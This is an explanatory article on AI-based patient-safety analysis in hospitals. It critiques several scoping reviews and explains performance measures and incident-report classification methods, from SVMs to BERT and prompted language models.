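# AI-Based Patient-Safety Analysis in Healthcare: What Scoping Reviews Find About Its Potential and Its Limits

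## Patient harm, the three jobs given to AI, and the measures used

Patient safety deals with harm from health care itself, such as a wrong dose, an infection from a catheter, a fall on the way to the bathroom, or a cancer that a doctor could have found a year earlier. Hospitals have traditionally studied such harm by having staff write reports and experts read patients' charts. AI-based patient-safety analysis uses software for part of that reading and judging.

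Most of this software uses machine learning, in which a program works out its rules from past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It usually uses data from the electronic health record, the patient's digital chart, which holds both coded data (tests, drugs, vital signs) and free-text notes. For the notes, developers use natural language processing, a family of methods for extracting information from text. Many now use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can process and generate text on instruction.

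### What counts as harm

An adverse event is harm to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness. Definitions differ in how much harm they require. The Harvard Medical Practice Study of 1991, the first large review of medical records to measure adverse events, required that the injury prolong the hospital stay or leave a disability at discharge. *Estimating the Frequency of Inpatient Adverse Events* (Hassan, Asif and colleagues, 2025) used a wider definition, now common, that counts an unintended physical injury from care if it leads to extra monitoring, treatment or hospitalization, or to death.

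Only some adverse events are preventable. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives two cases from the Harvard study. One patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the arteries. The stroke was not preventable, because the patient needed the examination, was not at high risk of stroke, and received standard care. The other patient, a man with rectal bleeding, had only a limited bowel examination, and his doctor reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread, and the reviewers judged that a proper work-up might have found it while it was still curable. The primer also describes "ameliorable" events, which care could not have prevented but could have made less severe. For example, a new diuretic may unavoidably injure a patient's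 kidneys, but a blood test within a week would limit the damage.

Error and harm are separate things. A nurse who hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed has made an error, but if he notices and refuses them, the result is a near miss. A medication error is a mistake in prescribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a drug, whether or not it causes harm, so a double dose that does no damage still counts. The standard definition, in NCC MERP's *About Medication Errors*, also includes faulty labelling and packaging. An adverse drug event is harm from a drug, whether or not anyone made an error, so the term covers a first allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed antibiotic.

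An incident report is a written account by staff of something that harmed a patient or could have. It usually combines a short narrative with fixed fields for the date, place, type of event and severity.

*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (2023) provides a good recent figure for how often hospital patients are harmed. Nurses and then doctors reviewed a random sample of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6% of admissions. The doctors judged 222 of the 978 events preventable. A preventable event occurred in 6.8% of admissions, and a serious preventable event in 1.0%. Drugs accounted for 39.0% of all events, and surgery and other procedures for 30.4%.

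### Why harm is hard to count

Other counts are much lower. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites Canadian data showing harm in about one in 17 hospital stays. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, summarized in *Adverse event reporting in healthcare*, found 8.6 adverse events per 100 admissions and classed 52.6% of them as preventable. The counts vary partly because studies differ in their patients, their definitions and the tools used to detect harm. Hassan and colleagues tested two lists of "triggers", clues in a chart that often accompany harm, such as an unplanned transfer to intensive care, on nearly the same 100 patients at a South Asian teaching hospital. They found one adverse event using one list and 30 using the other.

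Incident reports depend on someone recognizing harm and taking the time to write it up. The inspector general of the US health department checked whether hospitals knew of harm events that its own reviewers had found among hospitalized patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the hospitals had failed to capture half of them, often because a hospital defined harm so narrowly that staff did not think the event qualified. An earlier inspection, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that incident reporting systems had captured only 14%. The newer figure also counts other surveillance systems, so the difference between the two is not a reliable measure of progress. De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse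 Event Detection*, attribute under-reporting largely to fear of blame or litigation and to the lack of useful feedback. Nurses write most of the reports and doctors relatively few, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measurement of Patient Safety* (2019).

Hospitals have more reports than they can handle. Chen and colleagues count over 4.4 million submitted by staff in England between 2020 and 2022. Most reports never get a full investigation, which takes time, expert knowledge and the cooperation of several departments.

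Hospitals already produce billing and discharge codes, but these can miss most of the harm recorded in patients' charts. After the patient leaves, a coder or doctor assigns standard diagnosis codes from the paperwork and marks the conditions that arose in hospital. Connolly, Unbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Validating adverse events in administrative healthcare data in Ireland*, compared these codes with the full charts for 1,000 admissions of older patients to one hospital, looking for pneumonia, urinary tract infection, pressure ulcers and delirium. The codes contained 96 of the 302 such events found in the charts (31.8%), including 10 of the 71 pressure ulcers. Irish coding rules contribute to the gap, because a coder may not mark a condition as hospital-acquired when the notes leave it unclear whether the patient arrived with it.

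Results from South Korea are worse. *Accuracy assessment of patient safety incident (PSI) codes and present-on-admission (POA) indicators* (Pyo, Choi and colleagues, 2024) started from 1,032 confirmed adverse events. About a third had a diagnosis code of the right type, and only 90, or 8.7%, also had the marker for a condition that began in hospital. Codes are more accurate in some places and for some conditions. *A scoping review of the methodological approaches used in retrospective chart reviews* (Connolly, Kirwan and Matthews, 2024) collected 56 studies that checked coded data against charts. Of these, 31 found the data inaccurate, 11 found them accurate, and the rest had findings in between.

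The remaining method is chart review, in which trained readers go through the whole record. Researchers widely treat it as the best method available, but it is slow. The Irish team's two reviewers took from October 2023 to April 2024 to review their 1,000 admissions. In the South Asian pilot, reviewing a file with the trigger list that worked took a median of 29 minutes, and four more doctors then went over every suspected event until all agreed. That hospital treats more than 50,000 inpatients a year, so the first reading alone would take about 24,000 hours.

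Chart review is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. Even highly trained reviewers usually agree only moderately on whether an adverse event occurred, according to AHRQ PSNet, and they may also disagree on whether it was preventable. The Irish codes contained 42 events that the chart reviewers had not found, and the team could not establish whether the codes or the reviewers were right. This matters for AI because testing a tool requires a reference standard, a judgement to take as correct. For adverse events, that standard is often the judgement of chart reviewers, so some of a tool's apparent mistakes may be the reviewers' mistakes.

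### Three jobs for AI

The first job is to find harm that has already happened. Suppose a nurse notes that a patient slipped beside the bed, but nobody files an incident report. A program that reads every note can find the entry and send it to the safety team. De Micco and colleagues describe a system of this kind that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 serious incidents that had never reached the hospital's management.

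A second group of tools predicts harm. For example, a model uses a patient's chart from yesterday to estimate how likely they are to fall today, and nurses can then give more help to the patients with the highest scores. *The potential of artificial intelligence to improve patient safety* (Bates, Levine and colleagues, 2021) cites a model that predicted falls about as well as the risk assessments already in clinical use, so a model that works may not improve on current practice.

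The last job is to catch errors as they happen, such as a clinician approaching a patient without cleaning their hands. Bates and colleagues describe an outpatient setting where sensors tracked hand hygiene and a learning algorithm issued immediate alerts. Compliance rose from 54% to 100%.

The three jobs differ in how quickly the AI must produce a result. A search for past harm can run overnight, with a person checking the results in the morning. A prediction is useful only if it arrives hours or days before the harm, and a warning about an error must appear within seconds.

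Researchers also divide the field by type of patient harm, or harm domain. Bates and colleagues use eight domains: healthcare-associated infections, adverse drug events, blood clots in the veins, surgical complications, pressure ulcers, falls, diagnostic errors, and deterioration (the worsening of a patient's condition in hospital, as in sepsis). Their review covers prediction, prevention and early detection of these harms, but excludes studies that use AI only to measure how often harm occurs.

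### What a scoping review can show

A scoping review maps how much research exists on a subject and of what kind. Reviewers set inclusion criteria, search the literature, and chart which problems the studies address and which data and methods they use. They might use a scoping review to find out what kinds of AI researchers have tried against falls and how they tested them. Reviewers conduct a systematic review to answer a narrower question, typically whether a treatment or practice works, such as whether fall-prediction models reduce falls. They also appraise the quality of each study.

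Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend scoping reviews for young fields where it is not yet clear which precise questions the evidence could answer. AI in patient safety fits that description. The studies differ so much in their patients, data and outcomes that an average of their results would often mean little.

*Scoping reviews* (Peters, Marnie and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method does not pool results statistically, so it yields no effect size, or combined estimate of how much difference a tool makes. Reviewers also don't have to rate the studies for bias, and often do not, so weak and strong studies count equally. Bates and colleagues list 47 articles on falls and 18 on pressure ulcers, which shows how much research each topic has attracted but not which tool a hospital should buy. They also forecast that AI will have its greatest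 impact on adverse drug events, deterioration and diagnostic errors. The mapping alone could not produce this forecast, which is an informed judgement they made by weighing the literature against the frequency, cost and preventability of each harm.

The label needs some care too. Peters and colleagues complain that many papers with "scoping review" in the title follow no recognizable method.

### The measures of performance

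Almost every study in this field reports its results using the same few measures, which an invented example can illustrate. In this example, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on 10,000 admissions, 200 of which involve the event it is designed to detect.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| No flag | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

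Sensitivity is the share of real events that the tool flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the event that it leaves unflagged, here 8,820 of 9,800, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the event is real, here 160 of 1,140, or 14%.

That last number is low, despite a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, because admissions without the event outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If 2,000 of the 10,000 admissions had the event, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,600 correct flags and 800 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 67%. A test set with many events can therefore make a tool look better than it would be where events are rarer. In two collections of incident reports that Chen and colleagues used from the same Canadian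 health system, high-severity events made up 38.8% of the reports that a committee had reviewed and 1.0% of all reports.

Accuracy, the share of all cases a tool gets right, misleads even more easily when events are rare. The tool in the example is right in 89.8% of admissions, while one that never flagged anyone would be right in 98%.

The F1 score avoids this trap by ignoring the cases that the tool correctly leaves alone. It combines positive predictive value (which computer scientists call precision) and sensitivity (which they call recall) in a single number between 0 and 1:

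F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

With 0.14 and 0.80, F1 is 0.24, because it is low when either part is low. F1 is common in work on text. De Micco and colleagues, for example, report an F1 of 0.84 for a language model that picked out relevant terms in discharge notes.

Most tools give each patient a risk score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cut-off catches more events but raises more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the event a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bates and colleagues cite a model for pressure ulcers in critical care with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the Braden Scale, an established risk score.

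An AUC does not depend on how common the event is, so it is useful for comparing models but cannot be used to estimate workload. If the tool in the example gave only a yes or no, its AUC would be a respectable 0.85, counting ties as half, but 86% of its flags would still be false.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the job. A safety team looking for past harm could read 1,140 charts instead of 10,000 and still find 160 of the 200 events. At 29 minutes a chart, this would take about 550 hours instead of more than 4,800. On a ward, the same tool would interrupt staff with six false alarms for every correct one. Staff who get too many irrelevant warnings begin to ignore relevant ones too, which is known as alert fatigue.

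## How the scoping reviews chose and counted their studies

Since 2020, five teams have published broad reviews of AI in patient safety. The reviews included between 36 and 392 studies each. The counts differ because the teams asked different questions, searched different databases and filtered the results differently.

Choudhury and Asan (2020), in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Safety Outcomes*, looked for studies that addressed changes in patient safety, not only a model's accuracy. Bates and colleagues (2021) mapped eight harm domains. Ferrara, Bertozzi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, sorted studies by the World Health Organization's classification of safety incidents. Nawawi, Ishak and colleagues (2025), in *The intersection of quality improvement, artificial intelligence and patient safety in healthcare*,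 focused on quality improvement, the organized effort to make care processes work better. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) ran the largest search, in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*. The 2020 and 2024 papers are systematic reviews, and the other three are scoping reviews.

| Review | Publication dates covered | Databases | Records found | Studies kept | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
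| Choudhury and Asan | January 2009 to August 2019 | PubMed, PubMed Central, Web of Science | 2,496 | 53 | Mostly positive results, but no common benchmark for comparing tools |
| Bates and colleagues | Up to 25 October 2019 | MEDLINE | 2,677 | 392 | Most promise for adverse drug events, deterioration and diagnostic errors; most algorithms tested only on old data |
| Ferrara and colleagues | January 2013 to 3 November 2023 | Scopus, MEDLINE | 297 | 36 | AI can support risk managers but needs human supervision |
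| Nawawi and colleagues | January 2020 to June 2024 | Scopus, PubMed, ScienceDirect | 1,207 | 36 | Most studies (21) concern support for clinical decisions |
| Xu and colleagues | January 2017 to April 2026 | MEDLINE, Scopus, Web of Science, IEEE Xplore, CINAHL | 43,394 | 275 | Five barriers keep accurate tools from improving care |

The record counts include duplicates, except for Bates and colleagues, who give only the number of unique records.

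Choudhury and Asan stated the strictest inclusion criterion but applied it loosely. Of their 53 studies, 23 concern drug safety, 21 concern clinical reports and nine concern alarms. The "patient safety outcomes" they list include a program that worked out what abbreviations in clinical study documents stood for, and a finding that money and emotion influenced patients' complaints. Many of the others measure how well a program sorted reports or suppressed false alarms. Their conclusion that the studies mostly reported positive changes in safety outcomes therefore does not mean that fewer patients were harmed.

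The selection of studies in two of the smaller reviews is hard to retrace. Ferrara and colleagues started with 297 articles, removed 25 duplicates and rejected 21 that did not meet their criteria. That would leave 251, but they kept 36. They presumably dropped most of the other 215 as off-topic, but they do not say how many. Nawawi and colleagues state in their abstract that they excluded non-empirical work, but in their methods that they included reviews and conceptual analyses. They also write that they excluded no study for quality alone, then report excluding five for low methodological quality. Some of the studies they kept are about predicting how patients will fare after a stroke, which mainly concerns the illness rather than harm from care.

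The reviews' totals also can't be added together, because the reviews overlap. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2025) includes 52 of the 662 records found in a February 2024 search, and two of those 52 are themselves reviews, one by Bates and one by Choudhury and Asan. It also includes a model that the drug company Roche developed to find clinical-trial sites that under-report adverse events. Choudhury and Asan counted that model too, as did De Micco and colleagues in their 2026 review, so a reader of all three could mistake it for three pieces of evidence. The model also concerns drug trials, not ordinary hospital care.

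### Bates and colleagues: 392 papers and eight forecasts

Bates and colleagues searched only MEDLINE, the main database of medical journals, for work published up to 25 October 2019. They accepted any study design, with or without a comparison group, and any setting from hospitals to patients' homes. They excluded work on robotics and papers not in English. One reviewer screened the 2,677 records, first by title and abstract and then by full text, and added articles found by hand. A single reviewer, either the same person or another, assigned each of the 392 papers to a harm domain.

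When only one reviewer screens papers, nobody else can catch a wrongly rejected one. Searching a single database also limits what the reviewer can find. Xu and colleagues later searched five databases and had 27,665 records after removing duplicates. At most 16,561 of these could have come from MEDLINE, so at least 11,000 came from other databases, although nobody knows how many of those were relevant.

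The table gives the number of papers in each domain, the figures Bates and colleagues collected on each harm, and their forecast. The costs are yearly totals for the United States.

| Harm domain | Papers | How common | Cost | Share preventable | Expected impact of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare-associated infections | 54 | 3.2% of inpatients | $10.7 billion (five infections) | 55–70%, depending on the infection | Moderate |
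| Adverse drug events | 52 | 2.1% of inpatients, during the stay | $30.0 billion | 28% | Major |
| Blood clots in the veins | 26 | 3.3% of inpatients | $15.1–30.4 billion | 70% | Moderate |
| Surgical complications | 81 | 16.0% of patients within 30 days of invasive surgery | $7.5 billion (emergency general surgery) | 42.1% (emergency non-trauma surgery) | Moderate |
| Pressure ulcers | 18 | 2.7% of inpatients | $28.2 billion | 97% | Moderate to high |
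| Falls | 47 | 1.1% of inpatients | $53.4 billion | 87.5% | Moderate |
| Deterioration | 84 | 3.6% of inpatients (sepsis) | $25.7 billion (sepsis) | 24.2% (deaths from complications of trauma surgery) | High |
| Diagnostic errors | 73 | At least 5.1% of outpatients | Over $100 billion | Unknown | "Vast opportunities" |

The papers add up to 435, not 392, because some address more than one harm.

The forecasts do not follow the paper counts. AI is forecast to have a moderate impact on surgical complications, which have 81 papers, and a major role in addressing adverse drug events, which have 52. Bates and colleagues weighed the literature against the incidence, cost and preventability of each harm, and also considered how well current methods already work. They give no formula or weights, and their figures are not comparable enough to combine in a formula. The cost of falls, for example, covers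 all falls among older adults, not just those in hospital.

The three harms that the authors most hope AI will reduce include the two with the lowest known preventability, adverse drug events and deterioration. This is because "preventable" here means preventable with present knowledge. Hospitals already know how to prevent most infections from catheters, so AI has less to add. They often cannot tell which patient a drug will injure, and a model that predicted this would make it possible to prevent some injuries that are unavoidable today.

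One could argue for the opposite ranking. If 97% of pressure ulcers are preventable and 2.7% of inpatients still get one, hospitals are failing to apply what they know. A tool that directed nurses to the right beds might then do more good, and sooner, than one that must predict reactions no doctor can foresee. Bates and colleagues give this view some support by rating pressure ulcers above falls and infections, partly because motion and fluid sensors now supply new data.

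The forecasts will also be hard to check. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Patient Safety*, a post by the review's authors, explains that hospitals know fairly well how many infections and falls occur but have much less precise figures for adverse drug events and diagnostic errors, two of the three harms the authors expect AI to affect most. A hospital that cannot count its diagnostic errors accurately will struggle to show that a tool has reduced them, and developers will struggle to find correctly labelled cases to train a model.

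Most of the 392 studies analysed old records. Most of the algorithms had neither external validation (testing the finished model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data) nor prospective evaluation (testing it on new patients as their care happens). Bates and colleagues describe the evidence as modest in every domain, so the forecasts are about what AI might do and are not estimates of harm prevented.

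The authors also had commercial ties to the field. IBM Watson Health, then IBM's health-care data and AI business, supported the work and employed three of the eight authors. Those three helped design the review, while four of the others analysed and interpreted the data. Bates also consulted for a maker of patient-monitoring systems and held equity in companies selling software for intensive care and for reducing medication errors. Those companies' products address deterioration and adverse drug events, two of the three favoured targets. The forecasts may still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for support from people without such interests.

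Bates and colleagues also left out a large part of the field by excluding studies that only measure harm, such as the surveillance of drugs already on sale. Their review is therefore a poor guide to AI's first task, finding past harm. Other reviewers found many such studies. Of the 36 studies that Ferrara and colleagues kept, 13 concern incident reporting.

### Xu and colleagues: from 43,394 records to 275

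Xu and colleagues covered a much wider range of work, including AI for diagnosis, prediction and decision support, as well as studies of its economic value. Their search returned far more results than three people could read, so they wrote rules for a program to do most of the sorting.

| Step | Decided by | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of five databases | – | – | 43,394 |
| Import failures and duplicates | Mostly program | 15,729 | 27,665 |
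| Exclusion rules | Program | 10,246 | 17,419 |
| Topic score | Program | 16,041 | 1,378 |
| Reading of titles and abstracts | People | 96 | 1,282 |
| Search for signs of stronger evidence | Program | 905 | 377 |
| Final score and eligibility check | Scoring rule (99), eligibility (2) | 101 | 276 |
| Last duplicate | – | 1 | 275 |

The topic score removed the most records. The program searched each title and abstract for five groups of terms and gave one point for each group it found: safety and quality, decision support, diagnosis, prediction, and a mixed group for implementation, economics and equity. Xu and colleagues wanted 1,000 to 3,000 records to read by hand. A threshold of two points would have left 5,564, so they required three.

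That threshold reflects the reviewers' workload. An abstract about predicting falls might mention only prediction and patient safety, score two points, and be excluded without anyone reading it. People read the 1,378 records that scored above two and rejected only 7%. Because so few of those were irrelevant, many eligible studies are probably among the 4,186 records that scored exactly two.

The later filters reduced the 1,282 records that people had already judged eligible or possibly eligible to 275. Xu did most of the manual work, and the two co-authors checked subsets without calculating how often they agreed. The team acknowledges that its findings describe the 275 records and not all the relevant literature.

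A note under the flow diagram contradicts this procedure, but the methods are the more reliable account. According to the note, automation tools alone excluded no records and people verified every exclusion. In the methods, however, the program excluded 10,246 records by rule and set aside another 16,041 that never reached manual screening. Even if the records set aside do not count as excluded, the methods describe no manual check of the 10,246 that were. Rules and scores account for 27,291 of the 27,389 removals between deduplication and the final assessment.

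Of the 275 records, 169 are reviews and only 106 report primary research or economic evaluations. The filters help explain this. An abstract that mentions three of the five topics is more likely to come from a broad overview than from a test of one tool, and the search for stronger evidence then let through any record that contained a trigger phrase for a review.

### What the validation counts can show

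Xu and colleagues report external or multicentre validation in 15 of 275 records (5.5%) and conclude that such testing is uncommon. But 169 of those records are reviews, which have no models of their own to validate. Among the 106 primary records, the share is 14%.

The same correction raises the share of stronger study designs: prospective or randomized evaluations make up 62 of all 275 records (22.5%), but 58% of the primary ones. Another 29 primary records (27%) had only internal validation or reported no advanced validation. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that most tools are tested on new patients.

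The validation counts do not show how common each type of validation is in the field, because the filter selected records partly by type of validation. A record passed if its title or abstract contained a phrase for prospective or randomized evaluation, a review, deployment or economic value. The program dropped records whose highest-ranked feature was external validation, testing at several sites or a comparison with clinicians. The 15 externally validated studies passed because they also had a higher-ranked feature. Each record is also counted under only one validation heading, so a prospective study at several hospitals may be counted as prospective and not among the 15.

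An earlier version of the same review shows how much selection matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), submitted in March, searched three databases to March 2025 and kept 80 of 6,566 records. Of its 24 prediction studies, 19 (79%) were retrospective. In the published version, only 13 of all 106 primary records (12%) are labelled retrospective. The two groups differ in subject, and another 27 records in the published version have mixed or unclear designs, but the field cannot have changed that much in a few months.

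Therefore, neither 14% nor 58% is a rate for AI in patient safety. To estimate one, reviewers would need to read the full texts of all the eligible primary studies or a random sample of them. Bates and colleagues state less precisely that most algorithms lacked such testing, but their selection did not favour well-tested tools. However, it covers only work published up to October 2019.

### The five barriers

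From the 275 records, Xu and colleagues drew five reasons why accurate tools may fail to improve care:

- Few tools undergo prospective or external testing before clinical use.
- A correct output helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. Just 13 records (4.7%) had measures of this, such as how often staff overrode an alert.
- Incompatible record systems make it hard to move a tool between hospitals, a problem that 54 records (19.6%) mention.
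- Developers seldom report whether a tool works equally well for different groups of patients. Only 20 records (7.3%) addressed this.
- Costs and long-term oversight remain uncertain. The team found four formal economic evaluations, all from western Europe, and 42 records (15.3%) that discussed regulation or monitoring over a tool's life.

The counts are low partly because Xu and colleagues worked largely from titles and abstracts, then checked only the flagged records by hand. They could remove wrong flags this way but not find studies they had missed, so a study that reported its override rates only in a table may have been counted as reporting none. The counts therefore reflect how often researchers mention these subjects prominently, which is probably less often than they study them.

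The barriers are the team's interpretation. The March version listed three (validation, implementation and infrastructure), and the published version added equity and economics. Both versions place the main obstacle outside the algorithms, and the published one concludes that the limit on clinical value is "no longer primarily technical".

The evidence does not establish that conclusion, because the team did not separate failed tools that predicted badly from those that hospitals used badly. The first barrier on the team's list even counts against the conclusion, because if few models have been properly tested at another hospital, nobody knows how many would pass. The list is more useful as a set of questions for a hospital to ask before it buys a tool.

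### How publication delay affects conclusions about language models

Every review covers only studies available by its search date, but readers go on using it for years. Bates and colleagues published 17 months after their search ended, Nawawi and colleagues after about nine months, and Xu and colleagues after fewer than five. Such a delay may matter little for a model that predicts falls from coded data, but it may matter more for large language models, which change much faster.

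The studies in a review are already out of date when they are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measures "evaluation lag", the age of the newest model in a study when the study comes out. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) uses a similar measure for 1,845 publications comparing language models and finds that the median model was 474 days old when the results appeared online. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, and was 531 in 2026.

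The two delays add up. If a study came out on 30 April 2026, the last day of Xu and colleagues' search, and tested a model of the median age for that year, the model would date from November 2024. It would be about 22 months old when the review appeared in September 2026. Most studies in the review are older than this hypothetical one.

Readers often cannot tell when a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Salahshoor, 2026) found that only 18.4% of full-text papers evaluating language models gave the date of the test. About half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. A reviewer who repeats such a conclusion applies a result about one old model to AI as a whole.

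The two oldest reviews contain no evidence about today's language models. Choudhury and Asan stopped searching in August 2019, and Bates and colleagues stopped two months later. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a scoping review of health-care studies published from 2016 onward, found no eligible study from before 2023. The forecasts by Bates and colleagues depend partly on AI's ability to use unstructured data, including free text, which language models now handle far better than the tools of 2019 did.

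Later reviews need more careful reading because they may use the same words for different technology. De Micco and colleagues' 2026 review reports an F1 of 0.84 for "large language models", but the figure comes from one study of a Swedish model based on BERT. BERT is an older design that developers train to label text, and it does not write answers on instruction. The other 14 studies in the review date from 2011 to 2021.

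Delay weakens negative findings most. Ferrara and colleagues concluded that AI could not fully replace people in reviewing incident reports, partly because abbreviations still needed a manual check. Their search ended in November 2023, so this finding describes the programs of that time and doesn't show what current ones cannot do. Good results may not carry over either, since a newer model may make different mistakes and needs its own test. A lack of trials is also hard to interpret while the technology is this new. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, randomized trials take one to two years from design to publication, and the first to evaluate large language models in clinical reasoning appeared only in late 2024.

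## Sorting and interpreting incident reports

A safety team needs to know what kind of event an incident report describes, how serious it was and why it happened. Software can now identify common event types well. It is less reliable at judging severity, especially outside the hospital that supplied its training data, and it often gets causes wrong.

### From free text to a category

Consider an invented report from a night shift:

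> Patient found on floor beside bed 03:10. Sleeping tablet given at 22:00 was 7.5 mg, chart says 3.75 mg. Graze to elbow, no head injury. Ward one nurse short.

An experienced reader would label this as both a fall and a medication error and rate the harm as minor. They would note two possible causes, the double dose and the missing nurse, and see that the report establishes neither.

Older programs start by turning the text into word counts. The simplest scheme takes every word in the training reports and gives a new report a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. A refinement, TF-IDF, gives more weight to distinctive words:

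weight = (times the word occurs in the report) × log(number of reports / number of reports containing the word)

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 reports, of which 900 contain "patient" and 50 contain "floor". With natural logarithms, one occurrence of "patient" has a weight of 0.1 and one occurrence of "floor" has a weight of 3.0.

A classifier then learns from labelled reports which words go with which category. One common type, the support vector machine (SVM), treats each report as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates two categories. In the invented report, "floor" and "bed" would count as evidence of a fall, and "tablet" and "mg" as evidence of a medication error.

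Word counts ignore word order, so "no head injury" adds to the counts for "head" and "injury" just as a report of a real head injury would. Developers often delete very common words before counting, and standard deletion lists include "no".

Newer models such as BERT represent each word as a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the words around it, so "injury" gets different numbers in "no head injury" than in "severe head injury". Developers first train such a model on a very large body of general or medical text, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled incident reports.

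Developers can use a large language model without training it further. They write a prompt that defines the categories and gives rules for doubtful cases, add the report, and ask for a label with reasons. They can also ask for causes in free text, whereas a classifier can only choose from a predefined list.

### Sorting by type of incident

*A systematic review of natural language processing for classification tasks* (Young, Luz and Lone, 2019) covers 35 studies of this kind. Many of the programs sorted reports by type and severity about as well as people did.

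In *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017) trained SVMs on a harder task, sorting Australian reports into ten incident types plus "others" and into four severity levels. An SVM separates only two categories, so they trained one for every pair, or 55 for the 11 type categories. Each new report then went through ten comparisons, each of which eliminated one category.

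The team trained the system on equal numbers of reports of each type. They tested it on a similarly balanced set, on a realistic mix from the same state, and on 6,000 reports from a hospital with a different reporting system. The table gives F1 scores for all types together and for four of them.

| Incident type | Balanced set | Realistic mix, same state | Different reporting system |
|---|---|---|---|
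| All types | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Falls | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Medications | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Infection | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Clinical handover | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The system worked well on falls and medications, which are common and have distinctive vocabularies, but failed on rare types of incident. Only 22 of the 6,000 reports from the other system concerned infection, and the published rates imply that the program found nine of them and wrongly flagged 59 other reports.

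Some of the errors occurred because the program was designed to return only one type per report, but about 30% of reports, like the invented one, fitted more than one.

BERT improved considerably on these results. *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025) used the same categories and the same training and test set sizes. The fine-tuned model's F1 for incident type was above 0.89 on all three test sets, including the one from a different reporting system.

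A model with a good overall score can still fail on rare categories. *Transformer Models Enhance Explainable Risk Categorization of Incidents Compared to TF-IDF Baselines* (2025) tested a German version of BERT on 617 reports from a university hospital in Würzburg. Its F1 score was 0.75 when larger categories counted for more, but 0.44 when all four counted equally. The largest category, "organization", had 443 reports and the smallest, "consent", had six. The model was right on 75% of reports, and a program that always answered "organization" would have been right on 72%.

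The most detailed test of a prompted language model is *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026). It used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model released in April 2025, to judge whether reports from Sweden's Västmanland region concerned medication errors. The model's answers matched the judgement of two expert pharmacists on 192 of 200 reports, or 96% (95% confidence interval 92.3% to 98.3%). Its mistakes included reading the name of a sales catalogue as a drug and not counting chlorhexidine, a disinfectant, as a medication.

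Writing the prompt took several attempts. More than 500 people had classified the region's 75,000 old reports, but not consistently. When the team put examples of these classifications in the prompt, the model agreed with the manual labels only about half the time. Explicit rules raised agreement to about 75%. The team then added the pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb and a second prompt that told the model to criticize its first answer. Pharmacists reviewed the cases where the two answers differed, and the team used their reviews to revise the prompt.

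The final system runs each of the two prompts three times, giving six labels per report. The team suggests accepting a label if at least five of the six agree and otherwise sending the report to a person. The invented report might well need human review, because it mentions a wrong dose but mainly describes a fall.

The model did worse at classifying the stage at which the error occurred, such as prescribing, dispensing or giving the drug. Its labels matched the pharmacists' on 153 of 200 reports (76.5%). The stage matters for prevention because a hospital would respond differently to a doctor who prescribed the wrong dose than to a nurse who picked up the wrong tablet.

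The 96% may also overstate how well the system would work in daily use. Krifors and colleagues describe the 200 test reports as medication error reports, but medication errors make up only 5–6% of the roughly 13,000 incidents the region records each year. The test therefore shows little about how often the model would wrongly flag other incidents. If it wrongly flagged 4% of them, it would add about 490 irrelevant reports a year to about 700 relevant ones.

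The paper calls the test "external validation", but the reports came from the same region that supplied the material for the prompt. AI Sweden's *Large language models to analyze healthcare incidents* (2026) reports that Västmanland is now working with other regions, including Västra Götaland and Skåne, in a national project, so a test elsewhere may follow.

### Finding the most serious reports

Severity is harder to judge than type, partly because the most serious events are rare. Wang, Coiera and colleagues achieved a positive predictive value of 92% for "extreme risk" reports in their balanced test set. In the other reporting system, only 23 of 5,950 reports were extreme risk. The program found 19 of them but flagged about 280 reports in all, so its positive predictive value was 6.8%.

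Many false positives came from alarming words in reports of minor events. One report concerned a problem with a death certificate, and others described what could have happened in a near miss. But the program also flagged 18 patient deaths that people had not rated as extreme risk, so some of the flags counted as mistakes were correct.

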